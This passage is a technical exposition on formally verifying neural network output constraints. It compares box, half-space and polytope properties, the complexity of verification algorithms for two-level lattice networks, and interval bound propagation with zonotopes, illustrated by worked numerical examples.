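c·y − d = (cᵀW)h + (c·b − d).

This is another weighted sum of the same hidden values. However many outputs the constraint combines, it becomes a requirement that the output of a one-output network with the same hidden layers be at most zero.

The translation also works in the other direction. Given a one-output network g, we can build a network with outputs y₁ = g(x) + x₁ and y₂ = x₁, where x₁ is the first input. The coupled constraint y₁ − y₂ ≤ d then holds exactly when g(x) ≤ d. The new network needs only two extra neurons per hidden layer to carry x₁ to the output layer. One half-space query and one single-output bound therefore have the same worst-case difficulty, up to a small change in network size.

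A polytope with several inequalities needs the maximum too, and ReLUs can compute it. For two numbers, max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v). The number v also has to pass through the ReLU layer, which would replace a negative value by zero, so the network carries v as the difference between two ReLUs:

max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v).

Bollig (2026) uses this three-neuron network as an introductory example in *Verification of Neural Networks*. For more than two numbers, the network compares them in pairs, then compares the winners in pairs, until one remains. With p numbers, this takes ⌈log₂ p⌉ extra layers, and 3(p − 1) extra neurons if p is a power of two. A finite box on ten outputs has twenty inequalities, so it needs five extra layers and 61 extra neurons.

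Suppose that the small network from the earlier sections must satisfy both y₂ ≤ y₁ and y₁ ≤ 2. The differences are y₂ − y₁ = −h₁ and y₁ − 2 = 2h₁ + h₂ − 2, so the new output is

y′ = max(−h₁, 2h₁ + h₂ − 2).

For x between 0 and 1, this is the larger of −x and 2x − 2, which is never positive. For negative x, the first term is zero and the second is at most −1. The largest value of y′ is zero, so both constraints hold everywhere.

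Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, apply this rewriting to any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". They write each inequality so that a positive number means it holds. They then express "or" as a maximum and "and" as a minimum, and the property is true if the final number is positive for every input. An earlier paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), uses the same construction with non-strict inequalities. Bunel and colleagues say the rewriting does not make the problem easier, since the ReLUs in the original network already make it NP-hard. It does let a single procedure handle properties that earlier tools had to break into several queries. The rewriting can change how tight a verifier's approximate bounds are, but not the exact answer.

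This argument does not apply to two-level lattice networks. For a fixed number of inputs, Ferlez and colleagues can verify these networks in polynomial time, because the affine pieces of each output can be read directly from the weights. A weighted sum of two lattice outputs is no longer in that form, so the rewriting that makes boxes and half-spaces equivalent for deep networks does not produce another lattice network. For lattice networks, one constraint may therefore be harder to verify than the other.

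### How many queries each requirement needs

Even if individual queries are equally hard in the worst case, the total computation may still depend on how many there are. The table counts the linear inequalities that a verifier has to prove if it treats them one by one.

| Permitted outputs | Inequalities | Number for ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Box with finite limits on m outputs | 2m | 20 |
| Correct class ahead of every rival, K classes | K − 1 | 9 |
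| Polytope with p facets (flat sides) | p | p |
| Total absolute deviation of m outputs at most r | 2ᵐ | 1,024 |

The last row is a ball in the sum-of-absolute-values norm, the set of outputs with

|y₁ − q₁| + … + |yₘ − qₘ| ≤ r.

Each absolute value is the larger of yₖ − qₖ and qₖ − yₖ, so the condition holds exactly when the sum is at most r for every choice of signs. With m outputs, this gives 2ᵐ inequalities. If the requirement limited the largest deviation instead of the total, the permitted set would be a box with equal sides, which could be described by 2m inequalities.

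A single query can replace exponentially many. Because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which Sälzer and Lange also use to repair the 3-SAT proof, one extra layer of 2m neurons can compute the total deviation. The verifier then checks one upper limit on that total. For ten outputs, one query on a network with 20 more neurons replaces 1,024 queries on the original network. The single query may be harder than any one of the 1,024, but the number of added neurons grows linearly with m, while the number of separate queries grows exponentially.

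For a box, the factor of 2m matters when a tool starts over for every inequality, and it matters more when the verifier runs inside a larger loop. Ferlez and colleagues point out that checking a controller together with the system it controls generally requires many verifier calls, and a box would multiply that number by 2m. The factor matters much less when one pass through the network bounds all the outputs together. It is also a poor guide to running time when a few difficult inequalities take most of the time. A search for a violation can stop at the first inequality that fails, while a proof must cover all of them.

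Differences between individual queries can easily affect proof time more than the number of output inequalities does. Katz and colleagues tested a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. They checked whether the same output always kept the lowest score when every value of a fixed input could change by up to δ. With δ = 0.1, the proof took 863 seconds around one starting point and 14,560 seconds around another. At the slower point, reducing δ to 0.01 cut the time to 6 seconds. The network and the form of the output constraint were the same in every case, so the number of inequalities could not have caused this variation.

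### Staying inside a set and staying outside it

A verifier can check a polytope's inequalities one at a time because they are joined by "and", but it can't do this when the network's output has to stay outside the polytope.

For a box with limits aₖ and bₖ, define

g(x) = the largest of aₖ − yₖ and yₖ − bₖ over all components k.

The output is inside the box exactly when g(x) ≤ 0. To prove that the network stays inside, the verifier must show that the maximum of g over all inputs is at most zero. Since g is itself a maximum, and the order of the two maxima makes no difference, the verifier can maximise each term of g separately and then take the largest result.

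To prove that the network's output stays outside the box, a verifier must show that the minimum of g is positive. Because g is a maximum of several terms, this problem does not split into a separate minimisation for each term, since different terms can be positive at different inputs. Minimising the terms separately tests whether one of them is positive at every input, which is a much stronger condition.

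Take the unsafe box from the first section, 1.5 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.5, which the small network avoids. The four terms and their exact minima over all inputs are:

| Term | Minimum |
|---|---|
| 1.5 − y₁ | −0.5 |
| y₁ − 2 | −2 |
| −y₂ | −1 |
| y₂ − 0.5 | −0.5 |

All four are negative, so no single component is enough to prove that the network is safe. But the minimum of g is 1/6, at x = 2/3, where the output is (4/3, 2/3), so at every input at least one component is outside its forbidden interval by 1/6 or more. This can't be derived from the separate minima, even though each is exact.

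The problem is the same for an unsafe polytope with coupled inequalities, where the network must violate at least one inequality at each input. A single half-space is the exception, because staying inside it and staying outside it each require satisfying only one inequality.

Hjort and Rezine define safety properties using unsafe boxes. Two vectors give the lower and upper limits of the unsafe outputs, and the network is safe if no permitted input produces an output within all of those limits. Their procedure computes an interval for each output over an input region and returns "safe" if the resulting box does not overlap the unsafe one. Two boxes are disjoint exactly when their intervals are disjoint in at least one component, so this test succeeds only if at least one output stays outside its unsafe limits for every input in the region. If the boxes overlap, the procedure checks an input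 from the region, such as its midpoint, for a real violation. If that input is safe, the procedure chooses a ReLU that could be either active or inactive and splits the region into at most three parts according to that neuron's state.

After a cut, a different output component can keep each part out of the box. In the small network, a cut at x = 0.6 is enough. To the left of the cut, y₁ is at most 1.2, which is below its bad interval, and to the right, y₂ is at least 0.6, which is above its bad interval. Any cut strictly between 0.5 and 0.75 also works.

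However, knowing whether each ReLU is active or inactive does not always decide the property. The ReLUs of the small network switch at x = 0, and for x from 0 to 1 the network is (2x, x). The exact output intervals there are still [0, 2] and [0, 1], which contain the bad box. A verifier can finish the proof by cutting the input interval again, or with a linear program that applies both pairs of limits to the same x. The limits on y₁ require x ≥ 0.75 and those on y₂ require x ≤ 0.5, so no x satisfies both.

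This is also why the decomposition in Ferlez and colleagues' tool applies only to safe boxes. The tool separately checks 2m statements joined by "and", each of the form "no input breaks this limit". Ferlez and colleagues expect the changes needed for unsafe boxes to be "more or less straightforward" but leave them to future work.

A solver that searches for counterexamples may need 2m queries for a safe box, but it can check an unsafe box with one query that imposes all 2m limits on the output of a single unknown input.

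## Two-level lattice networks: an algorithm that gains from separate bounds

In an ordinary ReLU network, the last layer can absorb the coefficients of any half-space, so a coupled inequality is no harder in the worst case than a limit on one output. In a two-level lattice network, by contrast, each output has its own affine functions, which can be read directly from the weights. Two published algorithms use this property. One accepts any output polytope, while the other accepts only boxes and has a much lower worst-case complexity bound.

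### The architecture

A two-level lattice (TLL) network with one output computes

f(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of [ min over i ∈ sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x) ],

where ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N are affine functions of the input and s₁, …, s_M are subsets of {1, …, N}, called selector sets. N now counts affine functions, not neurons. The network evaluates all N functions at x, finds the smallest value in each selector set, and outputs the largest of these M minima.

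Take one input x in [−2, 2] and four functions:

- ℓ₁ = x + 2 and ℓ₂ = −x, with s₁ = {1, 2}
- ℓ₃ = x and ℓ₄ = 2 − x, with s₂ = {3, 4}

The minimum of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ is a tent that peaks at x = −1, and the minimum of ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ is a tent that peaks at x = 1, both with height 1. The pointwise maximum of the two tents has two peaks and falls to 0 at x = −2, 0 and 2, so the output range is [0, 1]. The small network from the earlier sections also has a lattice form, y₁ = max(2x, −x) and y₂ = max(x, −x), in which each selector set contains a single function.

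Ferlez and Shoukry (2019) introduced the architecture in *AReN* to choose the size of a neural network controller before training it. They wanted the network to match a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first step, then plans again. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the resulting control is a continuous piecewise affine function of the system's state.

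Every function of that kind has a lattice form. A continuous function can switch between two affine pieces only where their values are equal, so the ranking of the N values at x determines which piece is active. Ferlez and Shoukry use an existing theorem that the lattice form needs no more selector sets than there are regions with a fixed ranking.

ReLUs can compute the minima and maxima by comparing values in pairs, as they do when a polytope constraint becomes a single upper limit. A linear layer before the minima, with a single 1 in each row of its weight matrix, copies the selected functions to the minima that use them. In Ferlez and colleagues' test networks, which had N = M, this construction took 256 neurons for N = 8 and 16,384 for N = 64.

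A network with m outputs consists of m such lattices in parallel. The lattices share only the input, whereas the outputs of an ordinary network usually share all the hidden layers.

### The algorithm for polytopes

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm for arbitrary output polytopes. The algorithm divides the input space into regions on which the network is affine, then solves a linear program on each region.

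The cuts are the hyperplanes where two affine functions of the same output are equal, ℓᵢ(x) = ℓⱼ(x). Each output contributes N(N − 1)/2 of them, one for each pair. Together they form a hyperplane arrangement, and no two functions of the same output change order inside a region of it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Enumerate the regions that overlap the input set.
2. In each region, use the ranking to find the active affine function of every output. This takes at most about m·M·(N + 1) comparisons, all of which the region's position has already settled.
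3. For each constraint c·y ≤ d, maximise c·y over the part of the region inside the input set. Every output is affine there, so this is a linear program.

If the maximum in any region exceeds d, the constraint is violated. Otherwise it holds. As in the brute-force check of a general ReLU network, checking a coupled inequality takes as much computation as checking a limit on one output, because only the objective changes.

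In the two-peak example, the four functions form six pairs. Two pairs are parallel, and the other four meet at x = −1, 0 (twice) and 1. These three points divide [−2, 2] into four intervals, and the network is affine on each. Its maximum on each interval is 1, which proves a limit such as f ≤ 1.5.

The cost depends mainly on the number of regions. H hyperplanes in n dimensions form at most

C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, n)

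regions, where C(H, k) is the number of ways to choose k hyperplanes out of H. For fixed n this grows like Hⁿ/n!. There are 2ᴴ ways to pick a side of every hyperplane, but most of these combinations describe an empty set. The algorithm therefore needs a way to find the non-empty ones without trying them all. Ferlez and Shoukry use reverse search, a method from the 1990s that moves between neighbouring regions by crossing one hyperplane at a time.

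Let q be the number of output inequalities, p the number of inequalities that define the input set, and LP(t, n) the cost of a linear program with t inequalities in n variables. For a fixed number of inputs, Ferlez and Shoukry prove a worst-case running time of

q · O(mⁿ⁺² · n · M · N²ⁿ⁺³ / n!) · LP(mN² + p, n).

The arrangement has about mN² hyperplanes, ignoring constant factors, and therefore about mⁿN²ⁿ/n! regions. Enumeration contributes another factor of n·mN², and finding the active functions contributes a factor of m·M·N. Adding these two factors for each region would give a tighter bound than multiplying them. The bound for the box algorithm below also multiplies the corresponding factors, so this does not distort the comparison much.

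The same paper treats ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their cuts are the hyperplanes where a neuron switches between active and inactive. With h hidden neurons, the running time is

q · O(m · n² · hⁿ⁺² / n!) · LP(h + p, n).

All the outputs share these h hyperplanes, which do not depend on the constraint being checked. For a network with one hidden layer, this algorithm therefore gives boxes no advantage per inequality.

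### Checking an upper limit

Fast BATLLNN, a tool by Ferlez and colleagues, checks the 2m limits of a safe box separately. Each output has an upper limit b and a lower limit a.

The upper limit is the easier one. A maximum exceeds b exactly when at least one of its terms does, and a minimum exceeds b exactly when all of its terms do. The output therefore exceeds b at x if and only if some selector set sⱼ satisfies

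ℓᵢ(x) > b for every i ∈ sⱼ.

For a given selector set, these are linear inequalities in x. Together with the inequalities for the input set, they form a linear feasibility problem, in which the verifier checks only whether a solution exists. The verifier solves at most M such problems and can stop at the first violation.

In the two-peak example, violating f ≤ 1.5 under s₁ would require x + 2 > 1.5 and −x > 1.5, so x would have to be both above −0.5 and below −1.5. Under s₂, x would have to be both above 1.5 and below 0.5. Both cases are impossible, so the limit holds. The method also proves y₁ ≤ 2 for the small network, which interval arithmetic could not do. A violation would require 2x > 2 or −x > 2, and neither is possible on [−1, 1].

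Linear programming solvers work with "at least" and not "greater than", which creates a complication when the output only touches its limit. For f ≤ 1 in the two-peak example, the conditions x + 2 ≥ 1 and −x ≥ 1 have the solution x = −1, where f is exactly 1 and the limit holds. After finding a feasible point, the tool therefore looks for one that strictly exceeds the limit, which takes at most N further linear programs per selector set. The total cost is

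O(M · N · LP(N + p, n)).

The number of inputs n affects this bound only through the size of the linear programs, so the running time stays polynomial as n grows. A small change to the algorithm gives the exact maximum of the output f. For each selector set, a linear program maximises a new variable v subject to v ≤ ℓᵢ(x) for every i in the set. The largest of the M results is the maximum of f.

### Checking a lower limit

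The output at x is below a if and only if every selector set contains at least one function with ℓᵢ(x) < a. That function can differ from set to set, so the condition isn't a single system of linear inequalities.

Trying every way of choosing one function from each selector set would mean solving |s₁| × … × |s_M| linear feasibility problems, one for each choice. Twenty sets of two functions already give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 problems.

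Ferlez and colleagues avoid this because all the problems use the same N hyperplanes, ℓᵢ(x) = a. These divide the input space into regions, and within a region each function stays either above or below a. The tool enumerates the regions and lists the functions that are below a in each one. If every selector set contains a function from the list, the output is below a throughout the region. The lower limit holds if this happens in no region inside the input set. The paper's pseudocode reverses this test, reporting a violation when a selector set has no function below a, but its prose describes the test correctly.

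For f ≥ 0.5 in the two-peak example, the functions cross 0.5 at x = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The test gives:

| Region | Functions below 0.5 | Both selector sets represented? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 ≤ x < −1.5 | ℓ₁, ℓ₃ | Yes | Violation |
| −1.5 < x < −0.5 | ℓ₃ | No, s₁ is missing | Limit holds |
| −0.5 < x < 0.5 | ℓ₂, ℓ₃ | Yes | Violation |
| 0.5 < x < 1.5 | ℓ₂ | No, s₂ is missing | Limit holds |
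| 1.5 < x ≤ 2 | ℓ₂, ℓ₄ | Yes | Violation |

These violations occur at the two ends of the curve and in the dip between its peaks. The example is too small to show a saving, because it has five regions but only four ways of choosing one function from each set. But with twenty functions of two inputs, there are at most 211 regions, compared with the roughly one million choices above.

The stated cost for a lower limit is

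O(M · Nⁿ⁺³ · LP(N + p, n) / n!).

Fast BATLLNN searches the regions level by level from a starting region, where a region's level is the number of hyperplanes that separate it from the start. Several processors can explore a level at the same time, and the tool can discard a level once it has fully explored it. The search stops as soon as it finds a violating region, so disproving a false bound can take much less time than proving a true one.

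Upper limits are easier only because the architecture takes the maximum last. If a network took the minimum of several maxima instead, lower limits would be easier. Every continuous piecewise affine function can be written in both forms, but converting one into the other by multiplying out can create a term for every way of choosing one function from each selector set.

### Why the exponent halves

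For a network with one output and one inequality, the bound for the general algorithm becomes

O(n · M · N²ⁿ⁺³ · LP(N² + p, n) / n!).

The bound for the general algorithm contains N²ⁿ where the bound for a lower limit contains Nⁿ. The general algorithm has one hyperplane for each pair of the N affine functions, about N²/2 in total, while the box algorithm has one for each function. Raising these counts to the power n gives the two terms. The general algorithm also solves larger linear programs, because each region has more potential sides.

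The formula for the number of regions shows the size of the difference. For N = 20, the general algorithm has 190 hyperplanes with one output and 380 with two, while the box algorithm has 20 for each output it checks. The maximum numbers of regions are:

| Inputs | Box algorithm, per output | General algorithm, one output | General algorithm, two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 191 | 381 |
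| 2 | 211 | 18,146 | 72,391 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 1,143,326 | 9,145,651 |

For networks with one output, the general algorithm may have to visit about 9 times as many regions with one input, 86 times as many with two inputs and 846 times as many with three.

These maxima assume that the hyperplanes are in general position, but the general algorithm's hyperplanes are not. With two inputs, the lines ℓ₁ = ℓ₂, ℓ₂ = ℓ₃ and ℓ₁ = ℓ₃ always meet at a single point if they meet at all, since the first two equations imply the third. Each triple point removes one region from the maximum. Twenty functions form 1,140 triples, so the true maximum for one output is 17,006 rather than 18,146, a difference too small to affect the comparison. When Ferlez and Shoukry enumerated the regions for random networks, they also found slightly fewer than the general formula allows.

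### How much of the gain comes from decoupling

Ferlez and colleagues explain the gain by noting that a box bounds each output separately. They argue that the general algorithm cannot use the minima and maxima in the same way because half-space constraints couple the outputs.

The one-output case shows that this explanation is incomplete. If a network has only one output, a half-space constraint can't couple outputs. It is just an upper or lower limit on that output, so both algorithms solve the same problem. Yet the gap between 18,146 regions and 211 remains. In fact, both formulas that the paper compares are for a single output.

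The general algorithm computes more about the network than checking a limit requires. It identifies the active affine function everywhere, so it must determine how the functions are ordered relative to one another. The algorithm for checking a limit only has to determine which functions lie above a fixed number and which lie below it.

Neither paper separates this effect from decoupling, but the region counts make it possible. Consider a box on two outputs of a network with two inputs and N = 20:

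- The general algorithm applied to both outputs together has up to 72,391 regions.
- The same algorithm applied to each output separately has up to 2 × 18,146 = 36,292.
- The comparison with a threshold has up to 2 × 211 = 422 for the two lower limits, plus 2M feasibility problems for the upper limits.

Treating the outputs separately halves the number of regions, and comparing with a threshold then reduces it by a factor of 86. More generally, separating m outputs in a network with n inputs reduces the number of regions by a factor of about mⁿ⁻¹. With ten outputs, this factor is about ten for two inputs and about 10,000 for five.

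All the experiments in the Fast BATLLNN paper used networks with one output, so the speed-ups it reports can't be evidence for the value of decoupling.

Coupling could still matter indirectly, since the published threshold test applies to one output at a time. To find out how much, we have to extend the test to a constraint on two outputs.

### Constraints that mix two outputs

The following derivation appears in neither paper. Let the first output, y₁, be built from ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N with selector sets sⱼ, and the second, y₂, from g₁, …, g_N with selector sets tₖ. Suppose the constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≥ d.

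The sum of two lattice outputs is not in lattice form as it stands, but it can be rewritten that way. The smallest value in one set plus the smallest value in another is the smallest of all the pairwise sums, and the same is true of maxima. Therefore

y₁ + y₂ = max over j and k of [ min over i ∈ sⱼ and r ∈ tₖ of (ℓᵢ(x) + gᵣ(x)) ].

This is a lattice with N² affine functions and M² selector sets. The threshold test now uses the hyperplanes ℓᵢ(x) + gᵣ(x) = d, one for each pair (i, r). For N = 20 and two inputs, these 400 hyperplanes form up to 80,201 regions, compared with at most 72,391 for the general algorithm. The number of regions again grows like N²ⁿ, so this direct extension of the test removes the gain.

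A constraint on a difference, such as y₁ − y₂ ≤ d, gives the same number of hyperplanes, with one hyperplane ℓᵢ(x) − gᵣ(x) = d for every pair of ℓᵢ and gᵣ. The side of each hyperplane on which a region lies determines whether the constraint holds there.

An upper limit on a sum is an exception, because it couples the outputs but can take less computation to check than a lower limit on one output. To check y₁ + y₂ ≤ d, the verifier tests, for each of the M² selector sets in the combined lattice, whether all of the set's functions can exceed d at once. When M = 20, this requires solving at most 400 linear feasibility problems, without enumerating regions. The same method works for any upper limit on a weighted sum with positive weights.

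For the other coupled constraints, one can avoid the N² hyperplanes by adding a variable. The sum y₁ + y₂ is below d exactly when some number v satisfies

y₁ < v and y₂ < d − v.

If we treat v as an extra input, each condition compares a single output with a threshold. There are only 2N hyperplanes, ℓᵢ(x) = v and gᵣ(x) = d − v, but they lie in a space with n + 1 dimensions. For N = 20 and n = 2, the 40 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 10,701 regions. The same construction works for differences and for other weights, with the inequalities reversed where necessary.

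For N = 20 and two inputs, the maximum numbers of regions compare as follows:

| Constraint and method | Hyperplanes | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits on two outputs, checked separately | 20 for each output | 422 |
| One coupled inequality, extra variable | 40, in three dimensions | 10,701 |
| One coupled inequality, general algorithm | 380 | 72,391 |
| One coupled inequality, direct threshold test | 400 | 80,201 |

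Separate limits still take the least computation, but the gap is a factor of about 25 instead of more than 170. With the extra variable, the number of regions grows like (2N)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!, so the exponent is n + 1 instead of 2n. The two exponents are equal for one input, where the direct test has fewer regions (401 against 821). For two or more inputs, the extra variable gives the lower exponent. A constraint on k outputs needs k − 1 extra variables and kN hyperplanes, so the computation increases steadily as more outputs are coupled.

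All these figures are upper bounds for particular algorithms. They don't prove that every algorithm must do more work for a coupled constraint.

### A box on the next state of a controlled system

A box on the state of a controlled system can still mix the outputs of the network that controls it. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, studied systems in which the next state is

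Ax + Bf(x),

where x is the current state, f(x) is the control chosen by the lattice network, and A and B are fixed matrices. They wanted the smallest box that contains every possible next state. Each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the network's outputs, so bounding one coordinate can involve all the outputs.

For this problem they return to the general arrangement, with about mN² hyperplanes, and solve 2n linear programs on each region. The running time is

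O(mⁿ⁺² · n² · M · N²ⁿ⁺³ · LP(mN² + p, n) / n!),

which has the larger exponent again, even though the answer is a box.

Part of this computation comes from finding the box exactly instead of checking given limits. If the network has one output and only a limit on one coordinate of the next state needs checking, N hyperplanes are enough. Multiplying every ℓᵢ by the same positive weight and then adding the same affine function of x leaves a lattice with N functions. A negative weight exchanges the roles of the upper and lower limits.

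Computing the box does take less work than computing the exact reachable set, which is a union of up to O(mⁿN²ⁿ/n!) polytopes. Ferlez and Shoukry describe each polytope by its sides using Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes variables from a system of linear inequalities one at a time and can produce many new inequalities. This adds a factor of (mN) raised to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is the eighth power for a system with two state variables. The bounding box needs 2n linear programs instead of the elimination, so it avoids this factor.

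The paper also gives a method that ignores the lattice structure. It divides the set of states into small cubes and relies on a known limit K on how steeply the controller's output can change. A box accurate to within ε takes about (4w‖B‖K/ε)ⁿ cubes, where w is half the largest width of the state set and ‖B‖ measures the size of the matrix B. This count doesn't depend on the number of affine functions, so the method can need less computation for a large but gently varying controller. But halving ε multiplies the number of cubes by 2ⁿ, as also happens when a verifier splits the input set of an ordinary network.

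### Input dimension and network size

The polynomial bounds hold only for a fixed number of inputs. For N = 20, the box algorithm has at most 211 regions with two inputs and at most 616,666 with ten. With twenty inputs, the limit is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 because every combination of sides can occur.

Ferlez and Shoukry point out that a lattice network can represent the 3-SAT networks used to prove that verification is hard. They add that the lattice version may need a different number of neurons, but a direct encoding shows that its size is not the real obstacle.

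The network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable Xᵢ of a 3-SAT formula. The variable counts as true when xᵢ is above ½ and false when it is below ½. The function ½ − xᵢ represents the literal Xᵢ, and xᵢ − ½ represents its negation, so each function is negative when its literal is true. Each clause becomes a selector set containing the functions for its three literals. The minimum over that set is negative when at least one of the literals is true. The network's output is the maximum of these minimums over all clauses, so it is negative when every clause is true.

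If the formula is satisfiable, setting the inputs to a satisfying assignment of 0s and 1s gives an output of −½. If it is unsatisfiable, the output is at least 0 everywhere. The lower limit f ≥ 0 therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. For n variables, this network has only 2n affine functions and one selector set per clause, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can check lower limits on lattice networks in time polynomial in both the number of inputs and the size of the network. Upper limits remain easy to check, even for this network.

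Ferlez and Shoukry stress that their bounds concern the size of the lattice, not the complexity of the function it computes. Size becomes a problem when converting a deep network into a lattice. The lattice must store every distinct affine function, and in some deep networks the number of distinct affine pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

For example, let T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½). On [0, 1], T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T ten times takes 20 neurons and produces a zigzag with 1,024 pieces, each with a different affine function, so the equivalent lattice needs N = 1,024. Applying it twenty times takes 40 neurons, but the lattice then needs more than a million affine functions. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the lattice can therefore be exponential in the size of the original deep network.

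The number of selector sets, M, can also be large. The construction in *AReN* allows one set for every region where the ranking of the functions is fixed, up to 17,006 for twenty functions of two inputs. Many functions need far fewer sets, but the computation for both the upper and the lower limits is multiplied by M. A comparison that assumes M = N may therefore be optimistic for a converted network.

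Lattices can save space by storing an affine function once, even if the network uses it in many separate parts of the input space. This suits controllers that repeat the same response in different places.

Ferlez and colleagues do not study conversion. They expect the faster verification to be worth the possible loss of efficiency, and they note that a designer can avoid conversion by training a lattice controller from the start. That choice is reasonable for a controller with few inputs and a modest number of affine pieces. Converting a deep network that resembles the zigzag could take exponential time before verification begins.

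## How general-purpose verifiers handle separate and mixed constraints

Ordinary deep networks have no explicit list of affine pieces, as lattice networks do, so general-purpose verifiers bound the possible values of each layer in turn. The output constraint mainly affects the last step, where the verifier bounds either one output component or a weighted sum of several.

### Interval bound propagation

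Interval bound propagation (IBP) is interval arithmetic applied layer by layer. Let μ be the vector of interval centres entering an affine layer and r the vector of radii, or half-widths. A layer with weights W and constants b produces

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds on its output.

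In the small network, both hidden neurons have the interval [0, 1], which has centre and radius ½. The output weights are (2, 1) for y₁ and (1, 1) for y₂, so y₁ has centre and radius 1.5, and y₂ has centre and radius 1. This gives the loose ranges [0, 3] for y₁ and [0, 2] for y₂.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, estimate that computing the bounds takes roughly as much computation as two evaluations of the network, one for the centres and one for the radii, if the program has stored the matrices |W| in advance. One pass through the layers bounds every output. Checking one output instead of ten saves only the computation for nine rows of the last weight matrix, because the hidden layers need the same bounds either way.

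The limit y₂ ≤ 1 holds, but IBP cannot prove it because its upper bound on y₂ is 2. Although the constraint involves only one output, y₂ = h₁ + h₂ depends on two hidden neurons, and IBP does not account for the fact that they are never both positive. In an ordinary network, a decoupled constraint on the outputs is usually a coupled constraint on the last hidden layer. An upper limit on a lattice output avoids this problem because it splits into linear conditions on the input.

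### Merging the constraint into the last layer

For a mixed constraint, a verifier can recover some of the lost information at almost no cost. Suppose that IBP has bounded the last hidden layer h, with centre μ and radius r, and that the outputs are y = Wh + b. One way to bound c·y is to bound each output first and then apply the box test, which gives the upper bound

c·(Wμ + b) + |c|ᵀ|W| r.

The other way is to multiply c into the last layer before computing any output bounds. The sum c·y then becomes a single neuron with weights cᵀW, and its upper bound is

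c·(Wμ + b) + |cᵀW| r.

Gowal and colleagues call this "elision" of the last layer. They use it to tighten an approximate bound, and it is the same rewriting that turns a half-space into a limit on a one-output network.

The two formulas have the same centre, so only the radii differ. Hidden neuron j contributes rⱼ Σ |cₖ||Wₖⱼ| to the first radius and rⱼ |Σ cₖWₖⱼ| to the second, where both sums run over the outputs k. By the triangle inequality, the second contribution is never larger. It is strictly smaller if rⱼ is positive and some terms cₖWₖⱼ have opposite signs, because the neuron's effects on different outputs then partly cancel.

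For y₁ − y₂, the coefficients are c = (1, −1) and cᵀW = (1, 0), so h₂ cancels. The radius falls from 2.5 to 0.5 around a centre of 0.5, which tightens the interval from [−2, 3] to the true range, [0, 1], and proves y₁ ≥ y₂. Bounding each output exactly and then subtracting gives only [−1, 2], so a crude bound on the difference is more useful here than exact bounds on the separate outputs.

For a single component, c has one non-zero entry, so each sum over k has only one non-zero term. Nothing can cancel, and the two radii are equal. Merging therefore helps only with coupled constraints. In the small network, merged IBP proves the coupled constraint y₁ ≥ y₂ but fails to prove the decoupled constraint y₂ ≤ 1, the opposite of what the results for lattice networks would suggest. But coupled constraints are not always easier. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 3h₁ + 2h₂, where nothing cancels, and IBP gives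 it the range [0, 5] instead of [0, 3].

Merging adds little computation. If a classifier has K classes and the correct one is known, the merged layer has K − 1 rows of score differences instead of K rows of scores. De Palma and colleagues define IBP this way, combining the differences and the last layer into one linear layer. Comparing every pair among ten classes takes 45 rows instead of ten, but all 45 use the same bounds on the hidden layers.

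### Why interval bounds widen with depth

Merging removes the loss at one layer, but IBP incurs a similar loss at every other layer. After each affine map, IBP replaces the set of possible values with the smallest box that contains them, and the next layer starts from this larger box. Numerical analysts call the accumulated overestimate the wrapping effect.

The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) loosen quickly under repeated 45-degree rotations. The first rotation turns the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into a diamond, whose bounding box has sides √2 times as long as the square's. A second rotation would return the diamond to the original square, but IBP rotates the bounding box instead and gets [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. After eight rotations, the true set is again the original square, while the interval bounds are 16 times too wide.

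*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) studies the same process in n dimensions with random orthogonal maps, which rotate or reflect a set without changing distances. Each layer widens the interval bounds by a factor of about √(2n/π). The true bounding box widens by that factor only once, however many layers there are. With n = 100 and five layers, the interval bounds are about 32,000 times as wide as the input range, while the true bounds are about eight times as wide.

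The calculation leaves out the ReLUs, which cut off negative values and can narrow the intervals, but it explains why Krukowski and colleagues consider IBP unsuitable for certifying networks trained in the ordinary way. Gowal and colleagues obtained useful interval bounds by including them in the training objective, so the weights adapted to keep the bounds tight.

If a network had no activations, a verifier could multiply all its layers together and avoid the wrapping effect. ReLUs prevent this, so IBP can merge the constraint only with the last layer. When IBP checks a limit on one output of a deep network, the overestimates from all earlier layers therefore loosen the bound, just as they do for a mixed constraint.

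### Zonotopes

To avoid the wrapping effect, a verifier has to record how the neurons depend on one another. Krukowski and colleagues illustrate this with two expressions,

A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z,

where x, y and z each range over [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds A and B separately and places their sum in [−5, 9]. If the program instead keeps the expressions as they are and adds them first, x and y cancel. The sum is 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3]. This method is called affine arithmetic, and the sets it represents are zonotopes.

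A zonotope is the set of points

y = z + Gβ, with every βᵢ in [−1, 1],

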